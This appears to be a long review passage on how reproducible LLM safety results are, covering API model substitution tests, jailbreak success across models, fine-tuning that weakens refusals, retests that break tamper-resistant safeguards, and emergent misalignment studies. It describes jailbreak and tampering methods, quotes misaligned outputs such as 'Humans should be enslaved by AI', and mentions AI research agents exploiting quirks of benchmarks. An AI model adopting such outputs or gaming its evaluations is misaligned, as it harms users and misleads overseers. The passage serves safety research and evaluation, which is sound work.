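The test detects any difference in the text, so these failures do not show that a third of published safety results on hosted Llama models were wrong. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed most of the forced-start replies without changing the rate of harmful answers, so a host could fail an identity test and still reproduce a refusal rate. A failed test is a reason to measure refusals again on the host's copy.

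Passing such a test does not prove that a host is serving the original model either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same kind of test against hosts that wanted to avoid detection. It detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually at close to the 5% rate expected by chance. The test worked better for larger models, but a host could escape detection by sending only a fifth of requests to a substitute. An honest host may also fail the test because it uses different serving software.

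Newer methods have reduced some of these problems. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Jailbreak Foundry) tests models with questions about facts at the edge of their knowledge, where each model makes its own repeatable mistakes. The method caught all 155 attempted substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In simulations, it had a 95% detection rate when only 15% of requests went to the substitute. The team also checked 28 services on six platforms and found that seven did not match the model they were supposed to offer. Checking GPT-6 Astra, an expensive recent model, cost about 67 cents.

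All such tests need a reference. For a downloadable model, the released weights will do. For a closed model, the natural reference is the provider's own service, which can expose a dishonest reseller but can't show whether the provider has changed the model since a paper came out. That requires answers recorded at the time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheaper way to do this monitoring. It looks for prompts where the model finds two next tokens almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model alters how often each one appears. Monitoring these prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the output text. A laboratory could start monitoring on the day of its experiment and later show when the model offered under that name changed.

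### Mistaken and missing models

Model names can mislead even careful testers who have nothing to gain. Maple and colleagues mistakenly tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had helped write the prompts for one attack. Together AI served the model in 8-bit form as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, and the team noticed the overlap only after the test. They had also used the Turbo copy as one of three models for choosing the attack settings.

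They kept both the model and the attack, and worked out how far the overlap could have raised the model's unsafe rate. The model's unsafe rate $R$, written as a proportion, is roughly the average over eleven attacks. Dropping one attack with rate $r$ lowers the average by $(r - R)/10$. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the largest possible drop is

$$\frac{1 - R}{10}.$$

At an unsafe rate of 40%, for example, this would be six points. Maple and colleagues say the model's grade would not change. But the bound covers only the attack that Qwen helped write, and the other attacks' settings may also make them more likely to succeed on this model.

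The error also affects a more prominent result. Smaller models (up to 31 billion parameters) had a mean Resilience Gap of about 21 points, compared with 7.57 across the benchmark. Only three models are in that group, and one of them is the Turbo copy. Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary because the group is small, and the Turbo copy's inclusion is a second reason for caution.

The planned fix, matching models by checkpoint, is reasonable but difficult because rounding changes the weights in the compressed copy. Anyone comparing the files would conclude that they were two different models. The team needed a record of which checkpoint the host had started from.

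The two models that dropped out of the benchmark when Together AI changed its catalogue had downloadable weights, so anyone with enough hardware could still test them. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model once the provider withdraws it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which is about fairness audits of hosted models, separates *version drift*, where the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, from *product drift*, where the provider replaces or removes the model. In both cases, readers can't tell from the old result alone that it is out of date.

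After version drift, a second team can still measure a success rate but may not know that it describes a different system. If the model has been removed, the team knows that it cannot reproduce the original measurement. Others can still check the labels if the first team saved its responses, but they cannot generate new responses or try another seed. Models other than the target can also disappear, since some attacks use a second model to write their prompts and many papers use a hosted model as judge. Chao and colleagues chose an open model as their judge partly because GPT-4 was "subject to change".

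### Carrying a result over to another model

Once a model is retired, replication depends on how well old results predict results on its successors. The best evidence on this is the ten-model comparison in Jailbreak Foundry, in which Fang and colleagues used the same requests, judge and harness for all 30 attacks.

GPT-5.1, released in 2025 and the newest commercial model in the set, had an average attack success rate of 29.5%, but almost no individual attack had a rate close to that. Six attacks never worked, while the two versions of JAIL-CON succeeded on 90% and 94% of requests. GPT-OSS-120B, the most resistant model on average, blocked half of the attacks completely, but the Mousetrap attack succeeded on 82% of requests. Every attack succeeded on at least half of the requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

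The ranking of attacks also changes from model to model. The stronger JAIL-CON version reached 100% on Qwen3-14B and 94% on GPT-5.1, but 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. Tests on only the first two models would have made the attack look nearly universal.

Fang and colleagues also compare types of attack. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers averaged 71.5%, while attacks that try many variants and keep the best averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, at 26.8% and 50.9%. The reversal depends on the two JAIL-CON versions, which are among only five attacks in the second group. Without them, that group's average on GPT-5.1 would be about 23.5%. The matrix shows convincingly that single attacks behave differently on different models, but it has too few attacks of each type to support firm conclusions about the types, including whether their ranking replicates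 on a newer model.

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether general ability predicts where an attack will work. They used language models as attackers, removing their safety training so that they would cooperate, and ran four attack methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. For each pair, they took the most successful method, allowing up to 25 attempts. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

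Success depended mainly on the difference between the two models. With exam scores $a$ for the attacker and $t$ for the target, and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, they fitted

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t).$$

Across most targets, the median values were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With these values, an attacker that scores 50% on the exam should succeed on about 7% of requests against a target that scores 73%. The predicted success rate is 72% if the scores are swapped and 31% if they are equal. A curve fitted on the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results well for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit.

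This is a reason to expect old success rates to be too high for new models, even if no developer patches anything, because the target improves while the attacker in the original paper stays the same. A low published rate can also become outdated, because a model that resisted every attacker available at its release may be vulnerable to a stronger open model released later.

A model's ability only partly predicts how well it resists jailbreaks. The three Llama 2 models and the smallest early Llama 3 were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a result on one generation was a poor guide to the next within the same family. In the Jailbreak Foundry matrix, GPT-5.1 had about three times the average attack success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, despite being the more capable model.

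The curve also applies only to attackers that write new prompts for each target. Many papers instead publish a fixed set of prompts, which seem to work less well on other models. Panfilov and colleagues note that even attacker models trained to break one target often do poorly on newer ones. The fixed GCG prompts in JailbreakBench succeeded 80% of the time on the model used to produce them but only 4% of the time on GPT-4, before anyone had a chance to patch against them.

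## How the fine-tuning recipe changes measured safety

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and some providers sell fine-tuning of their hosted models. A shop might train a model on its old customer emails, for example. The new checkpoint often refuses fewer harmful requests than its parent, even if the emails contained nothing harmful. A refusal rate published for the parent may therefore be wrong for models fine-tuned from it.

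### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model learns to refuse during training, and the behaviour sits in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the new examples more probable. Nothing in a pile of customer emails rewards the model for continuing to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) follows the weights through whole training runs on harmless data instead of comparing only the start and the end. The individual steps are small, but they add up to a drift in directions associated with harmful answers. (Training on narrowly harmful data can cause a wider change, known as emergent misalignment.)

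In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to study this loss of safety but ran into a more basic problem: they did not know how repeatable the measurements were. They used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and versions of two public question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match Dolly.

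Each model was trained on each dataset for five *epochs* (passes through the data), with a checkpoint saved after every epoch, and each run was repeated with five training seeds. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added 50 more. All the runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an *adapter*.

The test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 harmful requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. The harmfulness score is the share of requests for which a judge model classifies the response as giving substantial help. The requests don't use a jailbreak, so the score is a baseline unsafe-response rate.

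Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, and further epochs either raised it more or left it at the higher level. The size of the increase was much less stable across training seeds. The largest gap was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. A team that did only one run might have published either number.

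Part of that gap comes from sampling rather than the training seed, because Fraser and colleagues measured both scores at temperature 0.7. When they ran the benchmark five times on the same checkpoint at this temperature, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked twice for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model answered with a reprimand the first time and wrote the abuse the second time.

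Temperature also had a small effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that comparing single runs could have shown the opposite. Mistral showed no clear difference.

The control experiment tested whether the training procedure reduces safety regardless of the data. Fraser and colleagues used the same procedure to train Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Harmfulness ended up far lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one epoch but finished slightly less safe than it started. The content or format of the training data therefore seems to affect safety more than the training procedure does.

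Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but they link to versions without "Instruct" in their names. Meta and Mistral use that word to label models they have trained to follow instructions. The paper does not discuss this mismatch. If the team used the linked versions, those models had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase could come from the models learning to answer requests at all. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model trained on its own clumsy answers would not learn to follow instructions.

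Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found the same loss in Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did have safety training. But in their own small test of GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, the model became *less* harmful after fine-tuning on the same data. OpenAI's logs record a safety check on each new model, and they suspect that the company adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Partway through the test, OpenAI also flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because of the benchmark's questions, and they finished without ten of those questions.

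### Which recipe choices matter

Data is probably the most important choice in a fine-tuning recipe, but two datasets with the same number of examples can still contain different amounts of text. Fraser and colleagues used equal numbers of examples from Dolly and Alpaca, but fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca because Dolly's examples are longer. A difference between models trained on the two sets could therefore come from the content or the amount of text.

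The learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step) and number of steps also matter. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut the share of unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing these settings well, without making the models less useful. They conclude that the safety problem often comes from poor settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. By contrast, in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new skill. These limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are.

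These positions can both be true, because there may be a limit to what any recipe can achieve even if most people's recipes fall well short of it. Kim and colleagues' result shows that "fine-tuning on Dolly" is too vague a description to predict a refusal rate. But they counted unsafe responses by keyword matching, which is a crude method, so their figures of 16% and 5% are best read as a comparison between recipes.

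Settings also affect one another. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), which concerns forgetting in general and not safety, points out that reducing the batch size also increases the number of training steps for a fixed number of epochs. This may partly explain why studies disagree about the effect of epochs. Fraser and colleagues mention one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between the first and fifth epochs, and another in which it tended to rise.

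The training method can also affect measured safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that models keep their safety guardrails under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. A drop in safety measured after training on example answers may therefore not appear in models trained this way.

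The training seed is another source of variation, and in adapter training it also sets the adapter's starting values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes the case for varying the seed before comparing recipes, because the spread between otherwise identical runs shows how large a difference can arise without a change in recipe. In that project, which measured accuracy rather than safety, the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

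### What a new seed leaves alone

A new training seed can change how often jailbreak prompts succeed against a model without much changing which ones succeed. The best evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The study started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each base model went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

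For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between their per-prompt non-refusal rates, correcting for sampling noise. Models that shared a base model had a correlation of 0.984. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it slightly further, to 0.779.

Of 91 attack templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, their order reversed about a quarter of the time on another pretraining run, compared with 2% of the time after safety training with a new seed.

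The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models in the overall non-refusal rate, the individual base model 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%. So the seed affects the overall rate, as Fraser and colleagues found, even though changing it leaves the weak points mostly the same.

Anyone who wants to reproduce a jailbreak result needs the model's trained weights, because the pretraining seed is not enough to recreate them. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and starting weights, but on their own hardware. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated at only 0.844, not much better than models from different seeds. Tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic are evidently enough to change how training proceeds.

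The judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which an audit with human labels corrected to 27.8%. Human labels on four of the models still showed the gap between shared and separate pretraining runs, so the main result looks sound for small models like these.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A company that releases a model's weights can't monitor what people do with it, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning cannot easily remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR, which simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail.

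Their main tests use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. A successful safeguard keeps accuracy near 25%, the level of guessing, even after an attacker fine-tunes the model to restore the knowledge. The team ran 26 such attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other two subjects. Most attacks used 500 training steps, and each ran with three seeds. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so lower is safer.

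| Subject | No safeguard | Four other methods, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3–66.0 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3–47.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3–42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR looks far better than the alternatives here, but it lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by about 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledge that it resisted adapter-based fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates less consistently.

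A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, did less well. In the paper's table, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The text gives the first figure as 61.7% and reports that three other models, including the ordinary one, rose above 77%, which contradicts the table. The differences are small, but someone trying to reproduce the work would not know which numbers to aim for.

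### Retesting the safeguards

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise, using the checkpoints the original teams had released.

The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran it unchanged and got the published numbers. Then they shuffled the examples and repeated each test with five seeds. The published results were within the range of the new runs, but at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

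TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues used the official code to rerun three attacks five times each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. All three figures fell within the range of the reruns. But each attack also exceeded 60% in at least one run, close to the unprotected model's score, so the claim that the safeguard withstood these attacks was wrong.

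Other small changes had large effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a standard library, the attacks on both safeguards succeeded more consistently. Modest changes to the training settings and the format of the test questions also affected the results. Without any attack, the first released TAR checkpoint scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the official format, but above 45% when the questions used Llama's usual chat template and GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the full response. The model had therefore kept more of the knowledge than its official score indicated.

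A second TAR checkpoint fixed this weakness but was overcautious about ordinary biology, so "TAR" refers to at least two checkpoints with different faults. Training the second one on harmless data restored much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, which suggests that the method had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

Part of the disagreement is about how to summarise many attacks in one number. Let $H(a, s)$ be the harmfulness, or recovered accuracy, after attack $a$ with training seed $s$, for a set of attacks $A$ and a set of seeds $S$. The average and the worst case are

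$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|S|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{s \in S} H(a, s), \qquad H_{\max} = \max_{a \in A,\; s \in S} H(a, s).$$

If 26 of 28 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and the other two raise it to 65%, the average is 32.5%. That makes the defense look successful, but an attacker needs only one of the two attacks that worked. Something similar happened in the first version of the TAR paper, which reported an average over 28 attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of these used the same method and data with different settings. Only two used adapters, and both succeeded.

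The average is still useful to a company that fine-tunes a model once, without meaning to weaken its safety, and wants to know what usually happens. The worst case is the right measure for a determined attacker, but it can only go up as testers try more seeds and settings, just as an attack success rate rises with the number of attempts. Reports of a worst-case result should therefore include the number of tries.

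The TAR paper now makes a weaker claim. Qi and colleagues quote the original claim as resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current abstract refers to "hundreds of steps". The acknowledgements include several of the people who did the retest.

### TamperBench and other tests from 2026

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tests comparable by automatically searching for effective attack settings. They tested 21 models with nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and allowed 40 tries for each combination. From those tries, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Without that limit, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on the exam.

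The StrongREJECT benchmark scores the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing the help is. All 21 models, including five with special safeguards, scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against each. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

After tampering, Qwen3 models with post-training, the stage that includes instruction and safety training, were usually somewhat less harmful than the base versions, but instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were usually *more* harmful than theirs. Hossain and colleagues think that both kinds of Llama model refused about equally often but that the instruction-tuned ones gave better answers. Researchers who studied only one family could easily have mistaken its result for a general rule.

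The released TAR checkpoint lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards to three models themselves, using the default settings from the original papers. None of the safeguards withstood the full set of attacks. Their version of TAR reduced the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

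Some safeguards did help against a deliberately weak attack. With settings tuned for that attack, the Booster method reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Claims of limited protection may therefore be true if they name the model and the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best methods resist several hundred.

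Limited evidence suggests that larger models are no harder to tamper with. The same fine-tuning attack took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Qwen3-8B to 0.81, and it took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and its 8B counterpart to 0.83. These are preliminary checks on only two larger models. A 2026 forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, notes that nobody has yet rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with model size.

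Even a safeguard that survived every kind of fine-tuning might still fail against other attacks. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that two attacks that need little compute and no training raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on models with safeguards against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues on similar grounds that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of how well open models withstand tampering.

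### Training methods that work on larger models

Some safety results do carry over. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to fix ten problems, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and each attempt used about half an hour of training.

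The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each problem. For a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the measure of success was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Methods that significantly reduced general ability did not count.

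For all ten problems, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied a top method for each problem to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They trained the larger model afresh, so this result replicates the recipe on a new model. A refusal rate measured on the small model could still be wrong for the large one.

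Selection makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The winning score for each problem was the best of about 150 noisy ones, so it probably includes some luck, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. They also used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models. They made no choices based on Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations, so it is the less biased test. On Petri, the methods beat the untrained baseline for almost every problem and conversation length, including on the larger models.

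In an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* from April 2026, AI agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels that would work nearly as well as training with them. They reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching the model trained on correct labels. But when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic tried only one simple evaluation, which may have missed some of the method's effect. The company also noted that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with. The August project guarded against this by scoring each method on several benchmarks at once. When the researchers let agents optimise only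 one, the improvement did not generalise.

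## Emergent misalignment followed across models, seeds and checkpoints

Fine-tuning can change how a model answers ordinary questions as well as requests it ought to refuse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers on subjects unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes the reply "Humans should be enslaved by AI" to a request for philosophical thoughts.

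Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. They also trained some control models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that neither kind of control became broadly misaligned. Because of this result, the original team suspected that the model was picking up the bad intent that the insecure code implied.

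Since then, other teams have repeated the experiment with different models, seeds, training data and test questions, which makes it a good case for studying reproducibility. Even the original rates of misaligned answers varied a lot by model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports them as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

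### Eight questions or forty-eight

The 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. Betley and colleagues picked these eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had pre-registered, the rate was 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the broadest rerun of the insecure-code experiment, reports these figures.

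Picking questions after testing them can inflate a rate in two ways. Some questions may have scored high by luck, and their advantage should disappear in a newly trained model. Others may be better at bringing out the effect, and their advantage should remain. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o again, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and scored how well the answers agreed with human values. The insecure model scored 11.7 points lower than the secure one on the eight selected questions and 6.5 points lower on the other 48, so the selected questions are more sensitive to the effect. But the gap was 32 points for the question about a wish and only 2 for the one about a user who has had enough of her husband, so choosing a different eight could have made the overall gap much larger or smaller.

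On the selected questions, 7.5% of the new model's answers counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure model. The effect replicated, but the rate was less than half of the original 20%.

Some of the difference could come from the scoring. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judge models and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. When Drake and Eberstadt reran the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they got 400 answers, with a misalignment rate of 6.6% if they left out incoherent answers, 4.8% if they included them, and 4.0% if they also stopped counting answers written as code. All three are close to the original 4.7%.

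The direction of an effect seems to be much more stable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that at least 96% of 75 training runs lowered the misalignment rate under each of five cut-offs for the judge's score, but the average drop grew from 1.6 points at the most lenient cut-off to 6.7 at the strictest. The finding that insecure code makes GPT-4o's answers worse holds with a new training run and a new set of questions, but the 20% figure does not.

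A refusal test would have missed the effect almost completely. On StrongREJECT, used here to measure refusals of harmful requests, the insecure GPT-4o refused 98.1% and the secure one 99.0%. (There is also some doubt about what the odd answers mean. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the model has lost its inhibitions and not acquired bad aims.)

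### Twelve open models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each one with adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code, and repeated both runs with a second training seed. (One model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed.)

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a new test of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 for each of eight kinds of misalignment, including deception, power seeking and violence. Unfinished sentences suit *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model completed every sentence three times at temperature 1, giving 720 completions per model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. One sentence is about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the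 speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would reach for a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein call their sentences neutral, which is fair for this one, but others seem to invite misaligned completions, such as "When peaceful methods fail completely, the next step is".

Their measure is the difference between the two average scores,

$$\Delta = \bar{S}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{S}_{\text{insecure}}.$$

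Using the secure model as the baseline is sensible, because training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. A model counts as showing emergent misalignment if $\Delta$ is positive and statistically significant, with $p$ below 0.05, and as showing it consistently if this happens with both seeds. By that definition, two of the 12 models showed it consistently and three with one seed only:

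| Model | Parameters (billions) | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 | Second only |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude from this that the effect is "far from universal". That is probably right for insecure code, but "2 of 12" makes the models look more different than they are. Qwen3-235B passed on the first seed with a gap of 1.02, and Llama-3.1-70B failed with 0.99. Averaged over both seeds, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had larger gaps than Qwen3-235B, yet of the three only Qwen3-235B counts as consistent.

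The $p$-values also suggest that some tests had little data. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most about 5, so with 720 completions from each model the standard error of $\Delta$ can be no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{25}{720} + \frac{25}{720}} \approx 0.26.$$

A gap of 1.34 would then be at least five standard errors from zero, and its $p$-value would be far below 0.001, not 0.205. The 0.99 for Llama-3.1-70B would be clearly significant too. The tests must have used far fewer completions for these models, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge marked as code. Two of the three "one seed only" results may therefore come from a shortage of usable answers and be weak evidence about whether the effect depends on the seed.

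Two seeds would be too few to settle that anyway. Suppose a training recipe produces a significant gap on 60% of seeds. Two runs would then both show the gap 36% of the time, disagree 48% of the time and both lack it 16% of the time, so the same recipe could fall into any of the three categories. The spread between runs can also be wide. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times on data that gives the assistant a hidden persona, along with a system prompt meant to stop the persona from appearing in normal use. Under a slightly different system prompt, some of the trained models never adopted the persona and others adopted it in 90% of answers.

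The significance test has a subtler problem. It tests only whether two particular checkpoints differ, and they can differ because of the training data or because of chance events in training. On the second seed of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, the *insecure* model scored better than the secure one by 0.37, with $p = 0.038$. That difference probably reflects chance in training, not an improvement in the model's values from insecure code.

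Schreiber and Goldstein checked some of their choices. Every run stayed in the same category when they compared the share of badly scored answers instead of the averages, and the same two models still counted as consistent after a correction for running 23 tests. The results for those two models look solid, especially DeepSeek-V3.1's. The distinction between the other three and the models that showed no effect looks less solid.

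### Other training data, other methods

The low count of affected models also depends heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly more misaligned on the same test. Medical advice is a less demanding test of the original claim than code, because advice that endangers patients is closer to questions about harm. But other teams have found that the effects of training on bad advice spread to unrelated subjects, even in models far below the 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest as a threshold for insecure code.

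Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with the financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B, using Turner and colleagues' setup, which trains a single rank-1 adapter. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found it in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% to 34.5% on 168 prompts outside the training subject, after training on medical, financial or sports data.

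Insecure code seems to be a weaker trigger than incorrect advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and found a stronger effect from incorrect advice in each of eight fields, including law and car maintenance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of datasets, trained eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed each. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average misalignment rate was 0.00 after training on insecure code and 0.18 after training on incorrect financial advice.

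Training can change a model's behaviour even when the model scores zero on those eight questions. Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, on 3,202 test items. After training on insecure code, the rate of discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the gap between its starting value and its maximum. A team that ran only the eight questions would have missed this increase and reported a failure to replicate.

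Training on insecure code causes less misalignment than training on bad advice partly because of the format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote advice datasets as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average with the code format. The paper also found that a trained model misbehaves more on prompts that its parent model represents as similar to the training data. Askin and colleagues varied the topic and the task separately, and similarly found that misalignment learned from giving advice carried over well to advice on other topics but less well to other tasks, such as summarising. The usual test questions are open-ended and conversational, so they are better at revealing misalignment in models trained on bad advice than in models trained on bad code.

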